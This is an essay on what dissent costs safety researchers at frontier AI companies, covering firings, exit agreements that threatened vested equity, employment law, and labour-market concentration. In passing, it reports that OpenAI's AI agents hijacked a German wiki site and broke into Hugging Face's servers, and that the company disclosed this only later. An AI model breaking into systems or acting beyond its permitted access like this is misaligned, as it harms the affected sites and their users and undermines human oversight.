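# The career cost of dissent at frontier AI companies

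## Dissent at frontier AI companies and the losses it can bring

Tomek Korbak worked on safety at OpenAI and was its technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit a security incident. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues around the start of October 2026. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

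A researcher who loses a job at a frontier AI company can have unusual difficulty finding similar work, because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and most people who want to work on those systems have to work for one of them. An accountant who falls out with an employer can do much the same work at another firm, but someone who studies how to monitor the newest AI models may find that only three or four employers in the world have such models to study.

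Dissent is disagreement with an employer's conduct that a worker expresses inside the company, in public, to an outside evaluator or to an authority. The losses it can bring also matter to people who will never work in the AI industry, because outsiders know little about what happens inside it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. In such cases, employees are often the only other people who could have told anyone, so dissent is one of the few ways such knowledge gets out or gets acted on.

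### The companies, and why the work is hard to do elsewhere

A frontier AI company is one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the clear cases are OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which has its headquarters in London. Other companies are less clear cases. In January 2025, a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* also counted Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the data company Databricks among the places that build the foundations of modern AI. A person's choice of employers also depends on their work, so an engineer who makes training software run faster has more options than a researcher who wants to examine the single most capable model.

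The most obvious barrier to doing the work elsewhere is computing power. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, by the Brookings essay's estimate, and the teams that do it use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Those figures are nearly two years old and probably low by now. Anthropic has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) of the company's filing for a planned public share sale. No university has money on that scale, and neither do the "neo labs", smaller AI start-ups such as Mira Murati's Thinking Machines. The neo labs need fewer chips than the largest companies, but Fortune (2026) judged in January that they might struggle to get even those.

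Money would not fully solve the problem, because the companies hold unreleased models. An outsider can study a public model as any customer can, but needs the company's permission, on the company's terms, to study an unreleased one or the records of how it behaved during an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI let in METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, for six days, and critics complained about how little time and access METR got, Nolan reports. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, so access may improve, but for now an employee with ordinary access sees far more than an outsider.

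Colleagues are the remaining reason to stay. The Brookings essay cites an "accomplished AI technologist" who estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. This is one person's guess, reported secondhand, and the essay adds that the number has since grown. Still, much of the craft is not written down, and someone who leaves a frontier AI company leaves behind the few people who could teach it.

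Leaving is still possible. People who quit OpenAI founded Anthropic, and others founded Safe Superintelligence. Frontier researchers are scarce, as frontier jobs are, and the companies know they are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages that reached hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite in 2025, and researchers with "enormous leverage over their employers". Bargaining power varies a good deal from one researcher to the next.

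### Five forms of dissent

The risks of dissent depend on the form it takes. Researchers at frontier AI companies have mostly dissented in five ways: objecting internally, signing a petition, criticizing publicly while still employed, resigning publicly, and disclosing information to an evaluator, a journalist or an authority.

Internal objection is the most common kind of dissent and the hardest to observe. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" before he left in May 2024, but outsiders learned of the disagreement only when it ended. Companies do offer channels for objections, and OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Using a proper channel is not necessarily safe. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI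 #8* relays an account from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who says the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending the company's board a memo about weak security. By contrast, employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but credited the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology.

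A petition spreads the risk of dissent over many people. A company can easily dismiss one signatory, but it can hardly dismiss several hundred researchers when researchers are so scarce. More than 1,000 people backed a 2026 petition called "pacing the frontier", and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed other open letters when relations between the companies and the government were tense, according to Curi. A much smaller example is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 letter by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, whose text VentureBeat printed.

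Public criticism by a current employee has no such cover, but it happens fairly often. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction", and named commercial pressure as one reason they continued. Companies tolerate a lot of this. Curi describes "largely freewheeling" policies under which researchers post their views about the AI race, praise their own work and insult competitors. Criticising one's own boss is different from insulting a competitor, but some have done that too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

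In a public resignation, a researcher gives up the job and explains why. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic this way in September 2026, attacking its safety practices. Fortune (2026) reported that two colleagues who stayed, including Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, then publicly confirmed some of what he had said. Their dissent carried a different risk because they still had jobs to lose, while Coxon had already given his up.

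In all of these, the dissenter mostly expresses a view, whereas disclosure means handing over information. Someone who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger at a current or former employer is a whistleblower. The choice of recipient matters a great deal. According to the Brookings essay, some AI researchers have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer. Fortune reported that in 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, backed a court brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, and that several of them also signed an open letter on the subject. An evaluator such as METR is a more awkward recipient than a court or a regulator, because the company may itself have invited the evaluator in, and then the argument is about how much the employee was allowed to tell it.

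### What the law lets an employer do

Most American employment is "at will", meaning that either side can end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract says otherwise or the law forbids the reason. Race and sex are forbidden reasons. Retaliation, which means harming a worker for dissenting or reporting something, is illegal only for certain kinds of report. A company therefore does not have to show that a researcher it fires did anything wrong, or even give a reason. A researcher who wants to sue must first produce evidence that a forbidden reason played a part.

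In California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, the kinds of report that the law protects do not match the five forms of dissent well. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on social media that existing law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or law enforcement, or who report within the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to private outsiders such as AI safety organisations, and thought there probably should not be one. Nolan, who quotes him, concludes that the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October probably would not qualify for whistleblower protection. On this reading, a worried researcher who calls METR has less legal protection than one who gives a regulator the same facts, even if METR would understand them better.

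British law, by contrast, gives employees, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, a right not to be unfairly dismissed once they have served a qualifying period. The employer must show a reason from a short statutory list (conduct, capability, redundancy, a legal bar, or "some other substantial reason") and must have acted reasonably in treating it as enough to justify dismissal. An employment tribunal can examine both points. The qualifying period is two years, falling to six months in January 2027, so a recent recruit in London has been nearly as exposed as one in San Francisco. No qualifying period applies if the main reason for the dismissal was a legally protected whistleblowing disclosure. Even a British employee who wins usually gets money and not the job back, and money doesn't restore the access to frontier models that may have been their main reason for taking the job.

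### Adding up the cost

The possible losses fit into one expression:

**Expected cost = p × (equity lost + pay lost while searching + lasting loss of pay or of frontier work + cost of losing the right to stay)**

Here, p is the chance that dissent leads to dismissal or exclusion. Exclusion covers being shut out of the work without being formally fired, or being turned away by other employers. Strictly, p should be the extra chance that dissent creates, since people also lose jobs for other reasons. It varies with the form of dissent and the person. A star researcher whom rivals would readily hire presumably faces a lower p than a programme manager for making the same remark.

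Equity lost is the value of company shares that an employee held or was due to receive and loses by leaving. The amount is difficult to judge while a company is private, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that its shares have had no public market. Pay lost while searching for work is easier to calculate. Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers in August, according to Fortune (2026), so an engineer at that level would lose about $160,000 to $200,000 in six months without work, not counting any shares.

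Once the job search ends, the lasting loss is the gap between the old job and the best one the researcher can then get (the "outside option"), for as long as that gap lasts. Part of the loss is money. The rest is the loss of frontier work, which may matter most to many safety researchers. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Someone who believes that, and who thinks working at a frontier company helps prevent it, will not feel that a well-paid job at a bank makes up for the loss.

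The last term applies only to foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer. After losing their job, they may have only a couple of months to find another sponsor or leave the country.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in equity, $200,000 in pay while searching for a job and $1 million over the longer run, and has no visa at risk. The bracket totals $3.2 million, so the expected cost is $160,000 if p is 5% and $800,000 if p is 25%. A researcher with scarce skills may well have a small p but a very large bracket, so high pay does not by itself make the expected cost of dissent low.

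The expression treats a 5% chance of losing $3.2 million as no worse than a certain loss of $160,000, and few people with a mortgage would agree. It also omits smaller punishments, like Aschenbrenner's warning, unless they grow into exclusion. And it fits a public resignation badly, because someone who resigns accepts much of the loss with certainty, so p covers only the further risk that other employers will refuse to hire them.

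A researcher deciding whether to speak doesn't know the true value of p, or of several of the other terms, and has to guess. Fear depends on the loss the researcher expects, and that estimate can be much too high or much too low. In the example above, a researcher whose real risk is 5% but who believes it is 25% will behave like someone facing an $800,000 loss. An unexplained dismissal could produce this error. Colleagues who can't tell which act the company punished may reasonably start avoiding everything that resembles it. According to Forlini, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed wrote in a joint letter that what the company was telling people about their firing had made current employees "afraid to speak". The three have a grievance, but their testimony is about what employees believe, and it would be useful even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals were entirely correct.

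The losses that dissenters actually suffer and the losses that employees expect from dissent need separate evidence. Measuring actual losses requires knowing how many people dissented, how many of them lost their jobs, and what work they found afterwards. Measuring expected losses requires surveys, interviews and signs of caution, such as a preference for signing letters anonymously. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Evidence about actual losses also has a bias that is difficult to remove, because the people who dissent openly are disproportionately those with the least to lose or the most bargaining power. If they are unharmed, that is good evidence about people like them, but much weaker evidence about a junior colleague on a visa who decided to keep quiet.

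## Equity and pay that a researcher can lose

Much of a frontier AI researcher's pay is equity, which can take years to turn into cash. The employer has some control at several points in that process, whereas it can't take back salary it has already paid. A researcher who loses the job partway through can lose far more in shares than in salary.

### From grant to cash

Equity starts with a grant, the company's promise of a certain number of shares, which an employee usually receives on joining. Most grants are stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it is worth the difference between that price and the share's value at the time. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself. In its earlier years, OpenAI used a more unusual form, "profit participation units", which entitled the holder to a portion of future profits.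 The company decides the size of the first grant and whether any more follow, so a manager annoyed with a dissenter can cost them a lot of money by leaving them out of the next round of grants, without firing them.

The grant then vests, which means the promised shares become the employee's own over time. A common vesting schedule in Silicon Valley lasts four years. Nothing vests during the first year, a quarter vests at the end of it, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly instalments. Each instalment depends on still having the job, so the company can stop the vesting at any time by dismissing the employee. Companies mainly use vesting to keep people from leaving. Anthropic told investors that maintaining its "talent density" meant "retaining exceptional people", according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But vesting also makes dismissal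 expensive for the employee, whatever the reason for it.

A researcher who leaves can also lose vested options if they don't buy the shares in time, commonly within only about three months. At a private company, they must find the money to buy shares that have no open market.

Even shares that an employee owns outright are hard to sell while the company is private. The company may occasionally organise a sale, often called a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. It decides whether to hold one, how much each person may sell and whether former employees can take part. A stock-market listing ends most of this dependence on the company, but the company chooses when to list, and shareholders usually sign "lock-up" agreements that stop them selling straight away.

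### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could also lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the company's exit papers, or if they signed and later broke the terms. The papers included a general release, in which employees gave up legal claims against the company, and a non-disparagement clause, which banned them from criticising it for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate its terms. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a report that the software developer and blogger Willison excerpted.

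OpenAI's power to do this apparently came from a line in the original employment contract. A contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the line required departing staff to give up even vested units if they would not sign a general release. The contributor thought this was unenforceable because contract law generally does not let one side impose new terms without giving something in return, but cautioned that they had not seen the contracts or researched California law. Even if the argument was correct, a departing employee who relied on it might have had to fight OpenAI in court with most of their savings at stake.

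The practice seems to have begun in 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, says it stayed secret for so long because everyone signed the agreement and then could not talk about it. More than 500 people may have signed, by one estimate on the forum LessWrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had refused to sign the agreement, and that the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the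 confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so refusing to sign did not free him to reveal what he had learned at OpenAI.

OpenAI backed down within days. Piper later said that the company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which he wrote, "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he had been unaware of the provision. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the clawback terms. A chief executive would normally want to know about a power to cancel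 employees' main asset, although people do sign things they haven't read.

In a memo to former employees, OpenAI promised that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release people from existing clauses unless the promise was mutual. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. That seems right, so the outcome depended on one person being willing to risk most of his family's wealth and on a reporter taking up the story.

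Even if Altman is correct that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the clause may have kept hundreds of people quiet for years. A count of lost shares would miss this effect, because the people who signed under the threat kept their shares.

OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns, updated in January 2026, prohibits retaliation and permits employees to report to government agencies. AIWI's reviewers doubt that the promise against retaliation is legally binding. The promise in the 2024 memo also has a gap, because it covers cancellation of units but not exclusion from share sales. A private company can leave a former employee's units untouched and still keep that person out of its next share sale, leaving them with units that are worth a great deal on paper but that they can't turn into cash. OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Until the company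 publishes a prospectus, outsiders will not have a full account of its vesting and sale terms.

Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 a public discussion began about non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that it would not enforce them, and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. Someone who turns down severance to stay free to speak gives up extra money but keeps everything they had already earned, whereas OpenAI's papers put past earnings at risk.

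### What a listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and staff could sell 10% of theirs that day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

At that price, the options and restricted stock units that Anthropic had granted were worth about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The figure doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, but that is only about $5 billion in all, at an average of $2.91 per option. A more serious problem is that the total includes unvested awards. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires,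 reports say*, calls the sum an equity windfall for the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but some of it must be pay for work they have not yet done, and an employee who left tomorrow would not get that part.

Once a lock-up ends, the owner of vested shares can sell them on the exchange to any buyer, and Anthropic no longer decides whether a sale takes place or who may take part. The first release from lock-up covered up to 315 million shares belonging to staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further batches, which are not limited to employees' shares, follow on 15 December, on three dates in January and early February, and then in stages over the next year. Owners who have to wait risk a fall in the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed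 at $88.30 on their second, about a fifth lower.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a first release of shares that puts former and current employees in the same group, with a single 10% cap on the whole group's holdings. Being fired therefore does not appear to make a dissenter wait longer than current employees to sell shares in that release.

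Anthropic may keep some influence over when its current staff sell their shares. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that, before the listing, the company considered making rank-and-file employees use preset trading plans, in which a person gives instructions for future sales in advance. This would inconvenience employees, but it would give Anthropic much less power than deciding whether they can sell at all. The company has also created a class of employee stock, Class E, which its October filing describes as having votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights, so a researcher who lost it would lose a small say in the company but no money.

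Unvested shares still depend on keeping the job after a company lists on the stock market, and the listing probably gives the employer more leverage. Before a listing, an employee might reasonably discount a promised share that could be impossible to sell for years. Afterwards the share has a public price, and giving it up feels more like giving up cash.

### Two researchers on equal pay

An invented example, leaving out taxes, shows how much the split between vested and unvested shares matters. Maya and Tom do the same job at the same listed company. Each earns a salary of $300,000 and has $4 million in shares at today's price. Maya joined years ago, so $3.6 million of her shares have vested and she can sell them. Tom joined recently, and only $0.4 million of his have vested. The company fires them both, and each takes six months to find another job.

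| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | $3.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Unvested shares | $0.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Salary lost in six months | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| **Loss if vested shares are safe** | **$0.55 million** | **$3.75 million** |
| **Loss if the company also cancels vested shares** | **$4.15 million** | **$4.15 million** |

Tom loses nearly seven times as much as Maya, although their pay is identical. The last row shows what each could lose by refusing to sign exit papers that carry a threat like the one in OpenAI's old papers. Both could lose everything, so Maya's years of service no longer protect her. The threat puts another $3.6 million of hers at risk, compared with only $0.4 million of his.

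The figure for Tom is too high in one respect, because his unvested shares are pay for work he has not done, and his next employer will also pay him for working. If a rival gives him $2.5 million in shares over the same period, his equity loss falls to $1.1 million and his total loss to $1.25 million. A rival might not offer that much, especially if the shares have risen a lot since Tom's company granted them. Anthropic's employees hold options with an average exercise price of $2.91 on shares that sold for $83 in the offering. To make up for unvested options like those, a rival would have to match their current value, which could be many times what Anthropic meant to pay.

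Vesting also gives people a reason to put off dissent. Suppose Tom's remaining shares vest evenly over three years, and he receives $300,000 in shares and $75,000 in salary every quarter he stays. He might sincerely plan to speak up after the next vesting date, then find the following one just as attractive. New grants would keep this going for as long as the company wanted to keep him. If his concern is about a model the company is about to release, waiting three months may be as bad as saying nothing.

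### Whether well-paid people can afford to speak

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates from Hill.com that the listing made nearly every Anthropic employee a millionaire, with up to 2,800 holding more than $10 million and 600 early employees holding more than $100 million. These figures come from a model and describe paper wealth, much of which employees cannot sell yet. But even if the true figures are half as large, many employees will soon be able to live comfortably without another pay cheque, so it is fair to ask why dissent would threaten their finances.

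Wealth that a researcher already holds and can sell makes dissent easier. They can use it to cover a mortgage and legal fees, and a further $1 million matters less to someone with $10 million in the bank. Pay that has not yet vested makes dissent harder, because someone with $3.6 million left to vest has more to lose by being fired than almost any accountant or civil servant. Which effect is stronger for a given researcher depends mostly on how long they have been at the company, how much equity they have been able to sell and what another employer would offer them.

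People also differ in how much they care about money. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk by refusing to sign, while apparently hundreds of his colleagues signed. Not every signer was a silenced critic, because someone with no complaint against OpenAI gave up very little by promising not to complain. But the number of signatures suggests that a threat to equity is enough to get most people to sign.

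Anthropic's listing will offer a rough test of whether money is the main reason its long-serving staff have stayed quiet. If it is, they should become more outspoken during 2027 as their lock-ups end, and the change should be larger than among recent recruits whose shares have yet to vest. If not, perhaps they mostly agree with the company, or perhaps they are afraid of losing the work rather than the money.

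## How having few employers makes a lost job harder to replace

Tom's loss in the example above falls from $3.75 million to $1.25 million if a rival company gives him shares. Whether a real researcher gets such an offer depends on how many employers want their skills and whether those employers decide independently. Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when workers have few employers to choose from. Frontier AI fits parts of this theory well, but fits other parts badly because the workers are also scarce.

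### Monopsony power

The British economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) for a market with a single buyer, as a monopoly is a market with a single seller. The usual example is a mining town where one company owns the mine. Miners who dislike the pay have to leave town or learn another trade, so the company can pay them less than their work is worth to it. An employer has some monopsony power whenever workers have so few alternatives that it can worsen their pay or conditions without losing many of them, even if it isn't the only employer.

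In the textbook model, the size of the effect depends on how readily people leave. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage of its workforce that a company would lose by cutting pay by 1%. The model then gives

**(value the worker adds − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ elasticity**

If a 1% pay cut would drive away 4% of the staff, the elasticity is 4 and workers receive 80% of the value they add. If it would drive away only 1%, they receive half. In a perfectly competitive market, even a tiny cut would make all the workers leave, so they receive the full value they add.

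Alan Manning, an economist at the London School of Economics, did much to extend this theory to markets with many employers. Looking for a job takes time, people hear about only some of the openings, and they care about their colleagues and commute as well as pay, so even one employer among hundreds has some power over its staff. *Monopsony in labor markets* (Manning, 2021) reviews the growing evidence that employers have considerable monopsony power. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025) puts workers' outside options at the centre of the theory, because the distribution of those options determines what employers pay.

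Frontier AI companies may have monopsony power, as mine owners did, despite their high pay, because that power concerns the gap between what people earn and what they add. According to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026), Anthropic's staff costs have passed $100,000 per person per month. The base salaries it advertised for experienced engineers come to about $30,000 a month, so much of the rest is presumably shares. But a researcher on $1 million a year may add far more than that. An employer can also use its power to set terms other than pay, including how much criticism it will tolerate. A company may have to offer very high pay to recruit someone and still know that the person would struggle to find comparable work if it fired them.

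### Why the threat of dismissal works

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how much a worker must stand to lose before the threat of dismissal has any effect. In their model, each worker chooses between making an effort and shirking, and the employer catches only some of the shirkers. If a fired worker could immediately get an equally good job, dismissal would be no punishment and everyone would shirk. A worker makes the effort only if

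**chance of being caught × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ cost of the effort**

One company can increase what its workers lose by being fired if it pays more than its competitors. If all the companies raise pay, that advantage disappears, but they also hire fewer people at the higher wage, which creates unemployment. Workers then comply because anyone who is fired has to wait for another job. The faster fired workers find new jobs, the more an employer must pay to make its workers comply, and if they could find new jobs instantly, no wage would be high enough.

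The same reasoning applies to dissent if silence takes the place of effort in the model. An employee who wants to object will stay silent if the expected loss, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than the value they put on speaking. The model implies that the same threat of dismissal will deter someone with three possible employers much more than someone with three hundred. It also implies that generous pay can keep employees silent even when the company only meant to attract talent, since people who earn far more than they could elsewhere have more to lose.

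The model differs from frontier AI in two ways. First, all its workers are identical, so being fired carries no stigma, as Shapiro and Stiglitz point out. A real employer who hears that a candidate was fired for mishandling confidential information will think less of the candidate, which makes the real loss larger than the model's. Second, the employer in the model loses nothing by firing a shirker. A frontier company that fires one of the few people who understand part of its training system may hurt itself badly, so it will often hesitate, which lowers the dissenter's risk.

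### Counting the employers

The standard measure of how few employers dominate a market is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It squares each employer's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A market with a single employer scores 10,000, and one with a great many small employers scores close to zero. Suppose five companies employ 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the people who train frontier models:

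**30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250**

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same score, here about 4.4. The US government's 2010 merger guidelines treated a market as moderately concentrated if its index was between 1,500 and 2,500, and highly concentrated above that. The 2023 guidelines lowered the upper threshold to 1,800, which moves this invented market from moderately to highly concentrated.

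Someone just fired by the largest company faces a worse market than that, because only the other four companies remain as possible employers. For those four alone, the index rises to about 2,755.

In *Labor Market Concentration*, Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2017) used job advertisements posted on the website CareerBuilder between 2010 and 2013 to calculate the index for more than 8,000 American labour markets, each consisting of one occupation in one commuting area. The average market scored 3,157. In their main estimate, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of concentration lowers advertised wages by 17%, while a simpler comparison gives only 5%. The larger figure is based on changes in how many employers were recruiting for the same occupation in other places, which should filter out purely local causes such as a slump that reduces both hiring and pay. Azar and colleagues accept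 that this filter may be imperfect, and only about a fifth of the advertisements stated pay, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The invented AI market, at 2,250, is less concentrated than the average market in that study. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, a follow-up with a larger set of advertisements found that 60% of American labour markets were highly concentrated and that the average one had the equivalent of 2.3 firms recruiting. So having four or five possible employers is not unusual. But a nurse in a small town can usually find more hospitals by moving to a city, while a frontier researcher in San Francisco already lives in the city with the most frontier employers. Counting advertisements also gives higher concentration scores than counting employees would, because only some employers are hiring in any three months.

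The index depends heavily on which jobs are counted as part of the market. Economists can partly settle this by looking at how people change jobs. The research behind Equitable Growth's *Employer concentration suppresses wages for several million U.S. workers* used the résumés of 16 million Americans to find which occupations people move between. Without similar data for AI researchers, the shares below are invented, but they show how much the definition of the market matters.

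| Market | Invented shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 2,250 | 4.4 |
| Safety research on unreleased frontier models | 45%, 35%, 20% | 3,650 | 2.7 |
| All AI safety research | 25%, 20%, 15%, and twenty employers with 2% each | 1,330 | 7.5 |
| All machine learning | one hundred employers with 1% each | 100 | 100 |

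One person can belong to several of these markets. A safety researcher who is happy to test public models at a nonprofit has perhaps twenty more employers to try than one who needs access to unreleased models. An engineer who speeds up training could also speed up a bank's fraud detection, but may find the work dull.

Researchers may also narrow their own options by refusing to work at companies they consider reckless. People who dissent over safety are the most likely to have such objections, so they may have fewer acceptable employers than their colleagues do.

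### The odds of a new offer

A simple formula connects the number of employers to the risk of finding nothing. If N employers consider a candidate, and each makes an offer with probability q, then

**chance of at least one offer = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

If q, the chance that any one employer makes an offer, is 10%, a candidate has a 41% chance of at least one offer from five employers and over 99% from fifty. The number of employers matters much less to a candidate in high demand, since five employers give a 97% chance when q is 50%. If q is 5%, as it might be for a junior candidate, five employers give only a 23% chance, while fifty give 92%.

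The formula assumes that employers decide independently. If they all rely on one opinion of the candidate, from a shared contact or the same news story, extra employers improve the candidate's chance much less. If they always make the same decision, the chance stays at 10% whether there are five employers or fifty.

AI researchers must also guess what other employers would pay, and people tend to guess badly. In a 2024 paper, Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer compared German workers' beliefs about other jobs with what similar workers earned. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10% if they moved expected a change of only about 1%. They seemed to assume that other jobs paid much like their own, which led people in low-paying firms to underestimate what they could earn elsewhere. If highly paid AI researchers make the same mistake, some may underestimate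 how much pay they would lose if dismissed, and so speak more freely than they would if they knew.

### Where researchers move

Zeki Data, a British data company, has tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 60% of those who left DeepMind in the latest year went to three companies: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If no other destination took more than OpenAI did, a concentration index based on these moves would be between about 1,260 and 1,800. That is lower than the invented figure for frontier training, which suggests that DeepMind's staff have a reasonable range of alternatives.

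Most of these people probably chose to leave, however, and many must have had an offer before they resigned. A fired researcher has to start looking without an offer and has to explain the firing. Zeki's figures cannot show how fired researchers fare.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many recruits stayed for two years. Its figures are older than Zeki's and cover all kinds of staff.

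| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |

Growth like this is good for anyone looking for work. A company that expands its research staff by 152% a year must hire enough people to make that staff two and a half times as large by the end of the year. Moving is also common. In the retention figures, a third of OpenAI's recruits had left within two years, so having left is unlikely to look strange on a CV.

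SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic is therefore an obvious next employer for a safety researcher who falls out with OpenAI. A researcher who falls out with Anthropic can't benefit from its rapid hiring and would have to make the less common move, quite possibly to a company they trust even less.

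Researchers in Europe now have more choice of employer. By Zeki's count, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Mistral and Anthropic had gained most. DeepMind's contribution to the index for that region fell from about 2,400 points to about 350. In 2022 a researcher in London who quarrelled with DeepMind might have had to emigrate to do similar work, and that is less likely now.

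### Agreements and contracts that restrict moving

Employers can also limit workers' choices deliberately. Between about 2005 and 2009 Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other companies had secret agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. In 2007 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter. The US Department of Justice sued six of the companies in 2010, and they settled by promising to stop. About 64,000 engineers and other technical workers then brought a class action. A judge rejected a settlement of $324.5 million as too small, and in 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million.

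These companies competed hard for engineers in public while privately agreeing not to cold-call one another's staff, so visible rivalry does not prove that employers act independently. Still, nothing public suggests that frontier AI companies have a similar agreement, and their aggressive hiring from one another since 2025 makes one seem unlikely. A ban on cold calls would also do less harm to a dismissed researcher, who can apply for jobs, than to an employed one who never finds out what a rival would pay.

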